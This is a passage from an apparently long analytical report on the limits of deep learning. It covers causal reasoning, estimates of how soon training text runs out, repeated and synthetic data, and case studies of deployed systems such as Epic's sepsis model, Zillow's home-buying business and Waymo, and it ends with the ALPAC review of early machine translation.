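In the training systems, D never affected E, even indirectly. The researchers then tested the network on new systems where D was the strongest influence on E and the goal was to maximise E. No training example had shown that changing D could raise E, so the network had to learn this by experiment. It did so and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices also matched the expert's strategy better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value so far or following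 the correlations.

In another experiment, a cue marked five of ten variables as relevant. The network learned to test only the relevant ones, even in combinations it had never encountered in training. Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. After a few worked examples with explanations, it could apply such strategies to new cases.

This counts against at least the strong form of the "parrot" view, because a system that could only recite causal facts from its training data would have had nothing to recite about D and E. Pearl's point about observation still stands, because the network succeeded only by intervening during the test. The training was also unusually helpful, since it provided an unlimited supply of the expert's complete and nearly optimal experiments. Ordinary text contains many published findings but far fewer full records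 of how someone decided what to test next, which may partly explain why most of Liu's models needed a written procedure.

### Curve fitting and understanding

Pearl has said that deep learning's achievements "amount to just curve fitting", and that machines need causal reasoning. J. Mark Bishop, a cognitive scientist at Goldsmiths in London, quotes the remark in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it* (2020) and thinks it doesn't go far enough. He holds that computation can't understand anything, so a program with a perfect causal model would understand no more than a program without one.

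He draws on John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters. The man's written answers convince people outside the room that he understands Chinese, but he doesn't. On this view a computer is always in the man's position, so asking whether it grasps causation is a category mistake, like asking what colour a number is.

Bishop attributes AI systems' mistakes to a lack of understanding, which doesn't explain them well. A lack of understanding shared by every program can't explain why one program solves all 15 of Liu's systems while another fails most of them. It also doesn't help a buyer predict which AI system will fail. Bishop may still be right that no program understands anything, and no score on a causal test could prove him wrong.

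The practical reply to both Pearl and Bishop is that users need correct predictions of what will happen if they act. A hospital that wants to know which treatment will save more patients can check a model's answer against a trial, whether or not the model understands medicine. "Causal Parrots" itself takes a similar position at one point, counting a model as causal with respect to a question if the model can supply the right fact about the intervention, wherever that fact came from.

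Pearl's term "curve fitting" fairly describes how a network learns, but a curve fitted to records of experiments can predict the results of similar experiments. Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that a system that performs well enough across a wide range of interventions must contain a causal model, however it was trained. Pearl's criticism still applies when an intervention is unlike any in the record, such as a treatment that works differently from everything the hospital has tried.

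## Measurements of the supply of training data

Language models learn mostly from text that people have written, and developers use more of it every year. If the models improve because they train on more text, they should stop improving when it runs out. This worry is easier to test with numbers than worries about changing conditions or cause and effect, and it is separate from them. Researchers have estimated how much text exists, how fast developers are using it, and how well the possible substitutes work.

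### Model size, data and computing power

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that a simple formula fits the results:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on (a token is about 0.8 of an English word). The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from the results. E is the error that no model can avoid, because nobody can predict every word a person will write next. The second term is the error from having too small a model, and the third is from having too little text.

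Because the formula adds the terms together, a larger model can't make up for missing text. A developer with unlimited computing power and a fixed amount of text could shrink the second term to almost nothing, but the third would stay the same. The fitted value of β is a little under 0.3, so halving the third term takes ten to twelve times as much text. The older formula that Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar cite implied about 1,500 times as much, but it had no separate term for the unavoidable error.

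Training a model with N weights on D tokens of text takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a developer who doubles the size of the model has to halve the text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that it is best to increase both at the same rate, keeping about 20 tokens per weight. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. An earlier model, Gopher, had used about the same computing power on four times as many weights and only 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla got 67.6% right and Gopher 60.0%.

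A developer who follows this rule needs twice as much text to use four times the computing power. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of computing power for this kind of training at fourfold a year and that of web text at 3% a year. At those rates, the demand for text doubles every year while the supply hardly changes.

Many developers use even more text than the rule suggests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per weight is best only for minimizing error on a given training budget. A smaller model trained on much more text costs less to run afterwards, which matters to a company with millions of users.

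### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues made the best-known estimate of the supply in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) and revised it in 2024. They estimated that Google's index contains about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. These figures imply a supply of about 440 trillion tokens. Their central estimate, which allows for the uncertainty in each figure, is 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

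A lot of this text is junk. Villalobos and colleagues judged from earlier filtering experiments that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it without making their models much worse. But a model can train on the same text more than once, which they thought had the same effect as having three to five times as much data. If developers use 20% of the text and repetition gives a fourfold gain, the effective stock is 510 × 0.2 × 4 ≈ 400 trillion tokens. That is about the figure in their projection, although they give 300 trillion in a summary of the paper.

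One of the largest training sets that any developer had disclosed by then was Meta's for Llama 3, released in April 2024, with 15 trillion tokens. Training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. If that continued, the largest training set would equal the effective stock after t years, where

15 × 2.4ᵗ = 400, so t = ln(400/15) / ln 2.4 ≈ 3.75

This means the text would run out at the start of 2028. The paper's full model has a median of 2028 and a range from 2026 to 2032. If developers trained their largest models on five times as many tokens per weight as the rule recommends, the text would run out about a year sooner.

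Demand for training data grows so quickly that if the stock on the web were four times as large as estimated, about the top of the 95% interval, it would last only 19 months longer.

### The dates in late 2026

According to a 2024 PBS report, the researchers first forecast that high-quality text would run out in 2026, then changed this to between two and eight years ahead. One reason was that developers had learned to get more out of the data they had, which could easily happen again.

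Others think the text has already run out. Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune that Elon Musk said AI models had used up all human-made training data. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that the world has reached "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disputes Sutskever's view. On the trend above, the largest training set in late 2026 would have about 150 trillion tokens, a bit over a third of the effective stock. So either Musk was wrong or he meant only the text that developers consider worth using.

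Developers disclose so little that it is hard to say whether training sets are still growing 2.4-fold a year. OpenAI and Google did not report the size of the training sets for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so Villalobos and colleagues inferred it from estimates of the computing power used. If training a model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations and its developer used 20 tokens per weight, the training set had √(20/6 × 5 × 10²⁵) ≈ 13 trillion tokens. At 100 tokens per weight, the same computing power would imply about 29 trillion. An outsider who knows only the computing power can't tell which size is correct.

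METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had some inside access to Anthropic for an assessment it published on 5 November 2026. According to Globaia, METR saw no clear bottleneck in data, computing power or algorithms over the next twelve months. This is some evidence against an imminent shortage, but METR called its estimate subjective, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI, the research institute where Villalobos works, also concluded that developers could probably overcome any bottleneck before 2030.

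### Training on the same text again

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models to measure how useful repeated training data is. One model with 8.7 billion weights made a single pass through 178 billion tokens. Another of the same size made four passes through a quarter of that text, and its final error was only 0.5% higher.

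From all the runs they fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as the repeated text:

D′ = U + 15U(1 − e^(−R/15))

U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of passes after the first.

| Passes through the same text | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × U |
| 4 | 3.7 × U |
| 16 | 10.5 × U |
| 100 | 16.0 × U |

The last row is too optimistic. In the formula, extra passes eventually stop helping but never do harm, whereas real models start to memorise their training text and get worse at predicting other text. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

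Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the effect more directly. A token in a second pass was worth between 87% and 102% of a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after about four to ten passes, depending on how much training each weight received. With the amount of text fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million weights to 4 for one with 2 billion. If this trend continues, developers of much larger models, who all draw on the same web, will be less able to make up for a shortage of text by repeating it, but nobody has published the same experiment at their scale.

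Better training methods can help models learn more from a fixed amount of text. Kim and colleagues limited their training data to 200 million tokens but set no limit on computing power. They used weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero and so makes memorising harder, at up to 30 times the usual strength. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimated that standard methods would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result. Running many models for every answer would take a lot of computing power, but they kept 83% of the benefit of an eight-model ensemble by training a single small model to imitate it.

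Llama 3's training set was 75,000 times larger than the one Kim and colleagues used, so it matters whether the gain persists at that scale. They also ran tests with somewhat more text, and based on the trend, they expect that it will.

Two other methods give smaller gains. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) hid random parts of the input during training, so that the problem was slightly different on each pass. This had about the same effect as having 1.3 times as much text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing in computer code could double the effective amount of data, even for tasks that involve only ordinary language.

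The shortage is also uneven. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists medicine, mathematics, high-quality code and languages other than English among the fields where data is already scarce. After filtering, one large public collection has around 100 million tokens of Basque or Slovenian. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model on that much text with far more passes and weights than the usual rule recommends, which cut its error by more than half but took about 7,000 times the computing power.

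### Training on generated text

Language models can also write their own training text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models produce 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. A model trained on another model's output may copy its mistakes and add its own.

Shumailov and colleagues named this problem model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes their simplest case, in which the "model" is a bell curve. A program fits a curve to some data, draws new data from that curve, fits another curve to the new data, and so on. Each sample tends to miss the rarest values, so the curve narrows to a single point. With 100 samples per round and the standard maximum-likelihood fit, the variance shrinks by 1% a round on average, so about 5% remains after 300 rounds (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A language model would similarly lose unusual words, facts and styles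 first.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't throw away their old data. They trained small language models on simple children's stories, had each model write a new set of the same size, and trained the next model from scratch. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the error rose with every round. By the eighth round, a model with 125 million weights was writing nonsense such as "Grandma's possibilitant". When the researchers kept the original stories and added each new set to them, the error stayed level or fell, although by the fifth round only a fifth of the stories were original.

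They also proved a similar result for a simple linear model. If each batch replaces the last, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the batches accumulate, round i adds only 1/i² as much, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. Having more data doesn't by itself explain the difference, because when the training set grew just as fast but was entirely synthetic, round i added 1/i as much, and that sum grows slowly but without limit.

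This is fairly reassuring, but the language models were tiny, and OpenAI's models had written the "original" stories. In a similar test with pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly when the researchers kept the real images, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. Other researchers think that accumulation only delays collapse, or that collapse can occur even when real and generated data are mixed. The dispute is partly about the definition of collapse, since some researchers use the word only for error that grows without limit and others use it for any lasting damage. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable with purely synthetic data, but that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable.

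A developer who has kept a copy of the older web can therefore probably avoid the worst outcome. But a model learns nothing about the world by generating a million more stories, so the next model needs some new source of information to do better.

### Pictures, video and private messages

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the web's images are equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens of text and its video to about 1,350 trillion. Adding these to the raw stock of web text gives about 4.2 times as much data as the text alone, which they did not think was enough to prevent a bottleneck. Scientific records such as genome sequences are far more plentiful, but it is unclear how much a model would learn about language from them.

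Social networks and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens of text. Using all of it would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. It would also seriously breach users' privacy, and no single developer is likely to get all of the text because rival companies own the platforms.

Like a larger web, these extra sources and better methods last for a surprisingly short time if demand keeps growing 2.4-fold a year:

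| Measure | Multiplies the data by | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding parts of the input | 1.3 | 0.3 years |
| Mixing in code | 2 | 0.8 years |
| Images and video, if as useful as text | 4.2 | 1.6 years |
| Weight decay and averaged models | 5.2 | 1.9 years |

Even if all four gains multiplied in full, which is unlikely, they would make the supply last less than five years longer. Training sets can't keep growing at this rate for long, so if models are to keep improving into the 2030s, some of the improvement has to come from something other than more text.

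### Answers that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the attempts that succeed, is the most promising candidate for a new source of training data. The model generates the data itself, but this differs from the process that causes model collapse because a checker outside the model adds new information by sorting good attempts from bad. Villalobos and colleagues point to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. It needed no human games because the rules determine who has won.

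Fast checking matters because most attempts at a hard problem fail. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, it takes an average of 20 attempts to get one good solution. A computer that takes a second per check can check 20 attempts in 20 seconds, while an expert who takes an hour per check needs half a working week.

Checks also have to be very accurate. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts and 50 are right. A checker that accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones will accept 50 right answers and about 48 wrong ones, so nearly half of what the model learns from will be mistakes. This share rises on harder problems, because fewer attempts are right. A proof checker or a good set of software tests has a low enough error rate, but a person judging a business plan almost certainly does not, and may not find out for years whether the plan was good.

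Where answers are easy to check, the supply of data depends mostly on computing power and on having enough suitable problems. The theorems that language models have recently proved suggest that models can improve a great deal by training on such data. Villalobos and colleagues thought it much less clear whether synthetic data would be as useful where answers are hard to verify. Practice on checkable problems also doesn't tell a model what has changed in the world, such as how a new tax is working, so developers will still need fresh text or other observations, even if they need less of them.

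### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If a shortage of data were already holding models back, overall progress should have slowed. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Other models had improved by 6 points a year.

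| Record-setting model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

At the older rate, the record in June 2026 would have been about 143. Predictions of a general plateau by now were wrong. Villalobos and colleagues did not expect one. They thought developers would probably get past the shortage with synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient methods, though critics sometimes cite the researchers' dates as predictions of a plateau.

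The index is weaker evidence about the supply of text. Epoch AI counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so there is no separate trend after that date for models that learned only from text. Those models could have stopped improving while reinforcement learning kept the overall score rising. The timing fits that explanation, although developers were also using more computing power then.

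The index probably also gives too much weight to the tasks that reinforcement learning improves most, because tasks that a computer can mark are both much easier to test and suitable for this kind of training. Epoch AI looked for the same acceleration in other data, including a mathematics index and METR's time horizon, which is based on how long people take to do the tasks a model can complete. The mathematics index has the same bias, since its questions have definite answers. A model could improve by 14 points a year on such a scale while making little progress at negotiating a contract or advising a patient.

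## Deployed systems in changing conditions

A good test score is only useful to a customer if the system keeps working after installation, when nobody controls the conditions. Evidence from the field is harder to interpret than a laboratory experiment because a system can fail for several reasons at once. The world may have changed since training, but the training labels may also have been wrong, or the developers may have tested the system badly. A company can also lose money on a reasonable forecast by betting too much on it. Only failures caused by changing conditions support the claim that deep learning needs a stable world.

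### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, the example that Marcus and Gigerenzer both use, was a statistical model, not a deep network, but it did face changing conditions. It missed the first wave of swine flu in 2009, and that September Google introduced a new version built with data from the start of the pandemic (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011, *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*). The new version did better on the second wave, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*.

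Google also kept changing its search engine. In 2011 it began suggesting additional searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as fever. Both changes probably led more people to search for flu, whether or not they had it, and the model would have counted those searches as signs of illness.

Some of the problems existed from the start. The engineers had matched 50 million search terms against only 1,152 data points, so some terms were bound to fit by chance or because they were popular in winter, which is why the engineers removed searches about high school basketball by hand. A model that partly detects winter will miss an epidemic in spring. Better testing might have exposed that weakness before 2009.

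Kandula and Shaman (2019) argue in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* that the system was also less inaccurate than its reputation suggests. Critics had compared its estimates with the final official figures, which take weeks to settle because some clinics report late. Health officials at the time had only preliminary figures. Google's mean squared error was about 2.5 times that of the preliminary figures outside the 2012–13 season, and about 33 times during it.

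They then added a simple correction that used the previous three weeks of official figures and Google's own estimates, and refitted it every week. This cut the error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. Adding the corrected estimates to a flu forecast made it more accurate in every season they studied. Google had revised its model only three times, in 2009, 2013 and 2014, before it closed the service in 2015. The search data were still useful for tracking flu, but the model relating searches to illness needed updating far more often.

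### Scans for COVID-19

In 2020 researchers rushed to build programs to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and CT scans. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, found 2,212 papers from the first nine months of that year and examined 61 in detail. They judged none of the models fit for potential clinical use. The models were mostly research prototypes, so they are better evidence about why systems never reach patients than about what happens to systems in use.

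Of the 37 deep learning papers examined, 29 did not test the model on data from an outside source. Another paper's supposedly outside data included its own training images. Other papers used scans of children as the comparison group. Healthcare in Europe's *Machine learning for Covid-19 diagnosis* explains that because children were much less likely to get COVID-19, a program could score well just by telling children from adults.

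DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated what networks trained to detect COVID-19 in X-rays had learned. They used published methods, combining 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, gathered from scientific papers and websites, with about 112,000 X-rays of other patients from a single American hospital. Networks trained on this data did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain.

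The networks had relied partly on the small left and right markers on the X-rays, because their style differed between the two sources. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 shifted accordingly. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the shoulder region to the top edge of an image also raised the predicted odds.

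The move to Spain was a distribution shift, but it mainly exposed a fault in how researchers had collected the data. Nearly every difference between the two sources, however irrelevant to the disease, perfectly predicted the diagnosis. The networks would have been poor at detecting the disease even if no hospital had changed its equipment. Collecting better data isn't easy. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on positive and negative images from the same Spanish region, and those networks lost accuracy elsewhere too.

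Even a test at another hospital can fail to reveal that a network relies on clues other than the disease itself. Patient position was a clue to COVID-19 in both the American and the Spanish collections, so a network that relied on it would keep some of its accuracy when moved from one to the other, without detecting any disease.

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, sells a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its first version was a form of logistic regression, a much simpler method than deep learning. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built it from data on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

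*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it, was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and guessing gives 0.5. At the hospital's chosen setting, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18% of all patients, as Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

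Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, attributed the model's lower accuracy to its labels rather than to changes in medicine since 2015. He explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way can score well by recognising patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis. The Michigan team excluded scores from after clinicians had intervened, so those easy successes didn't count.

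The arrival of COVID-19 was a much clearer case of changing conditions. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first case. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Nurses at Michigan complained, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020.

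Part of that rise came from a fall in the number of patients, from 10,159 to 6,634, after the hospitals cancelled routine operations. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 daily alerts would have covered 14% of those who remained. The rest of the rise came from about 410 additional alerts a day. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so many of the new alerts may have been right, but they could still have overwhelmed the staff.

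Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses improved labels and a more flexible method based on decision trees, and hospitals can tune it to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | Alerts that were correct |
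|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The old version, still running silently in the background, had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. The new version was better everywhere, but the study can't establish how much of the gain came from local tuning and how much from the new method or labels. The old model's fixed weights came from data about ten years old, yet it still achieved a respectable 0.84 at one health system, so the passage of time can't have badly degraded its performance everywhere.

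Most alerts from the new version were still false, mainly because sepsis is rare. Out of 10,000 encounters at MetroHealth, about 180 would involve sepsis, and the model would catch 108 of them. It would also raise false alerts on 4% of the other 9,820, or about 390. Hospital staff could therefore find even a statistically accurate model exhausting to use. Data collection at each site began as soon as the new model went live, so the study is better evidence of how well a freshly tuned model works than of how long the tuning lasts.

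### Zillow's houses

Zillow, an American property website, also bought houses to resell at a profit. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). It then closed the home-buying business and cut a quarter of its staff. Zillow (2021) wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get, and forecast a further loss of $240 million to $265 million.

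The write-down averages about $31,000 for each home bought that quarter. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports that Zillow was offering about 7,000 homes to investors for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so the overpayment was roughly 8%. An error of that size would hardly matter to someone looking up the value of their own house, but it was ruinous for a company with thousands of houses to resell.

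Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said that home prices during the pandemic had proved far less predictable than the company expected. Of these examples, this one best supports the critics, because prices moved in ways that past sales would not have revealed.

Even a stable market would have been difficult. Suppose a program values half of all houses 5% too high and the other half 5% too low, so its average error is zero. If owners know what their houses are worth and accept only the high offers, the company overpays by 5% on every house it buys. More training data would help only if it made the individual valuations more accurate, and the company would still have to account for owners choosing which offers to accept.

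Zillow's business also magnified any mistake, because it bought three houses for every one it sold and was exposed to price changes until it resold them. Zillow said in a statement quoted in ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* that it would need to operate on a very large scale to make consistent profits, which would take too much capital for too low a return. Inman's *Zillow to shut down iBuying program Zillow Offers* (2021) reports that the housing segment lost $422 million that quarter. Profits from Zillow's internet business covered only part of that loss, so the company as a whole lost money after recent profitable periods.

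### Driverless taxis

City streets change constantly as councils dig up roads and shops put out new signs, and no training set fully covers how people behave. Driverless cars rely on deep learning to recognise their surroundings, so they should be among the systems most vulnerable to change. One headline forecast ten million driverless cars for 2020, but that forecast was wrong.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side collision and steered the car towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

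A person trapped under a car is a rare event, as is a mattress on the motorway, but neither means that driving conditions have changed. The company's dealings with regulators were a separate failure, and it is hard to tell how long the suspension would have lasted without that failure.

Waymo, a sister company of Google and Cruise's main rival, grew over the same period, from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are Wild*. Waymo's figures for its five main cities add up to about 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026.

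The most useful safety evidence on Waymo comes from outside the company. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places and years. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered a similar distance.

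| Comparison with human drivers | Driverless miles | Difference in crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance Institute, 2021–2024 | About 50 million | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes |
| Kusano and colleagues | About 57 million | 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries |
| Waymo's own figures, to June 2026 | About 271 million | 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse |

The percentages refer to crashes of different severity, so the table doesn't show that the cars became safer over time. Waymo's latest figure corresponds to 55 fewer serious crashes than expected, which implies that about 58 were expected and 3 happened. If bad luck had doubled the actual number to 6, the reduction would still be about 90%. Deaths are too rare for a confident comparison. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would have caused only about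 three deaths over the same distance.

Austin was an exception. The Insurance Institute found a higher crash rate there for Waymo's cars than for human drivers. Waymo had only recently started driving there without a person in the car, so the result may rest on too few miles to be reliable. Or the system may have been tuned to older markets and needed time to adjust to a new one. Later data from Austin, where Waymo had driven 21 million miles by June 2026, should help distinguish the two explanations.

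These results are strong evidence that deep learning can work in an open, changing environment, but weaker evidence that it can work in every such environment. As Quartz (2026) notes, Waymo's cars in this data drove only on city roads that the company had mapped beforehand. Waymo chose those roads, and it can wait to add another city until it is ready.

### Coping with change

Operators can watch for drift, a gradual change in a system's inputs or performance. The simplest way is to compare recent inputs and outputs with older ones. A hospital that counted daily sepsis alerts would have noticed the jump from 9% to 21% within weeks, without knowing which patients really had sepsis. But the count doesn't show whether the model has become less accurate or the patients sicker. It can also stay level while accuracy falls, if the same inputs now go with different outcomes.

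Measuring a model's accuracy requires correct answers to compare with its predictions. Suppose accuracy falls from 95% to 90%. In a check of 50 recent cases, the expected number of errors rises from 2.5 to 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 1,000 cases, it rises from 50 to 100, which chance is unlikely to explain. A hospital can usually find out within days whether a patient had sepsis, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower will repay a loan, and conditions may have changed again by then.

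Once an operator has found a problem, the obvious response is to retrain the model. The weekly correction to Google Flu Trends is a simple example. Retraining is harder when the system influences its own data. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early, the patient may never meet the formal definition of sepsis, and the useful warning would count as a false alarm in the data used to train a new model. The training period also matters, since a model retrained only on patients from April 2020 would have been badly suited to a normal year.

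Another approach is to restrict where or when a system is used. Waymo does this with its maps. Less visibly, Epic recommends ignoring its new model's scores in the first hour if the hospital has no blood count yet, because they are unreliable then. Between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at the four health systems met the definition during that period, so the study excluded them. Such restrictions make a product more dependable by excluding some of the cases customers wanted it to handle.

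People can also take over when a system fails, but only if they notice in time. Michigan's nurses noticed the flood of alerts, and they could still recognise sepsis in their usual ways while the software was paused. The Cruise taxi moved off within seconds, too quickly for a remote worker to do much. Checking alerts also takes staff time. At the 12% accuracy that Michigan measured, staff would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

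Language models can also keep up with change without being retrained. A model's weights contain nothing about events after its training, but in a method called retrieval, a search program finds current documents and adds them to the model's context along with the question. A customer-service model can then give the right answer about a shop's returns policy the day after the policy changes. Models can also use tools to look up information they haven't learned, for example by querying a stock database to find out what is in a warehouse.

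Retrieval makes an operator less dependent on up-to-date training data, but the model still has to look things up when necessary and select the right document. If a shop leaves an old policy on its website, the model may repeat it. The operator therefore has to keep its documents in order, which most businesses understand better than retraining a neural network.

A language-model agent uses such tools to carry out a series of actions, and it can do more damage because it acts on its mistakes. It may cope with a redesigned order form that would stop an older automation script, but it may also fill in the new form wrongly without anyone noticing. Operators can reduce losses by restricting what the agent may do alone. If an agent handles 1,000 refunds of at most $50 each and wrongly grants 2% of them, the loss is at most $1,000, but the same error rate would be intolerable for house purchases.

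### Failures that make the news

We can't tell from this evidence how often changing conditions make working systems fail, because nobody has a full list of systems to count from. Failures are also more likely to be investigated and reported than successes, such as a program that sorts invoices correctly for six years. Suppose 1,000 systems are in use and 50 fail. If the press covers half of the failures and 2% of the successes, a reader will see 25 failures and 19 successes, and might conclude that most systems fail when only 5% do.

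Other gaps in the record make AI look better than it is. A company that drops a system after a three-month trial has little reason to publish the results. Surveys of returns on AI projects may include some of these cases, but a manager who reports a disappointing return may not know whether the model, the data or the business plan was the cause. Companies also choose which successes to publicise, which is one reason to give the Insurance Institute's figure for Waymo more weight than Waymo's own.

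The studies of Epic's model are unusual because researchers could compare a commercial product's predictions with what later happened to patients. Epic told Wong and colleagues that 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, but their study covered only four health systems. Published evidence that the original version was inaccurate did not make all of Epic's customers switch. More than 100 organisations were still using it four years after the Michigan study, though some may have had better results than Michigan did, and others may never have checked.

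## The historical record of the first AI winter

Evidence from the time only partly supports the usual account of the first AI winter, in which researchers of the 1950s and 1960s promised too much, their programs failed on real problems, and the American and British governments stopped paying. The account combines four funding decisions and one book, but the funders had different reasons for cutting, and some of those reasons had little to do with the technology.

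### Machine translation

During the Cold War the American government wanted to read Soviet science. Over about ten years it spent $19.8 million on machine translation and related research. The Defense Department paid $11.9 million of this, the National Science Foundation $6.6 million and the CIA $1.3 million. The goal was to translate Russian technical papers into English that readers couldn't distinguish from an American scientist's. A demonstration in January 1954 raised hopes, but the program had a vocabulary of only 250 words and its developers had picked the 49 sentences it translated.

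Ten years later the three agencies asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and it formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) reproduces four systems' translations of a Russian article on space biology. One system translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets", and another translated "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics". Two gave "onion/bow" for a word that can mean either. The committee noted that the 1954 sentences had been more readable than these translations. In a test with physics papers, readers were 21% slower with raw machine output than with a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

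The air force therefore employed people to correct the output, which used up most of the savings.

| Source of translation | Cost per 1,000 words | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Air force computer, with human correction | $36 | 109 days on average |
| Air force's own translators | $40 | Not given |
| Air force contractors | $33 | Usually 65 days, plus 1.3 days per 1,000 words |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $16 | 15 days for 50 pages |

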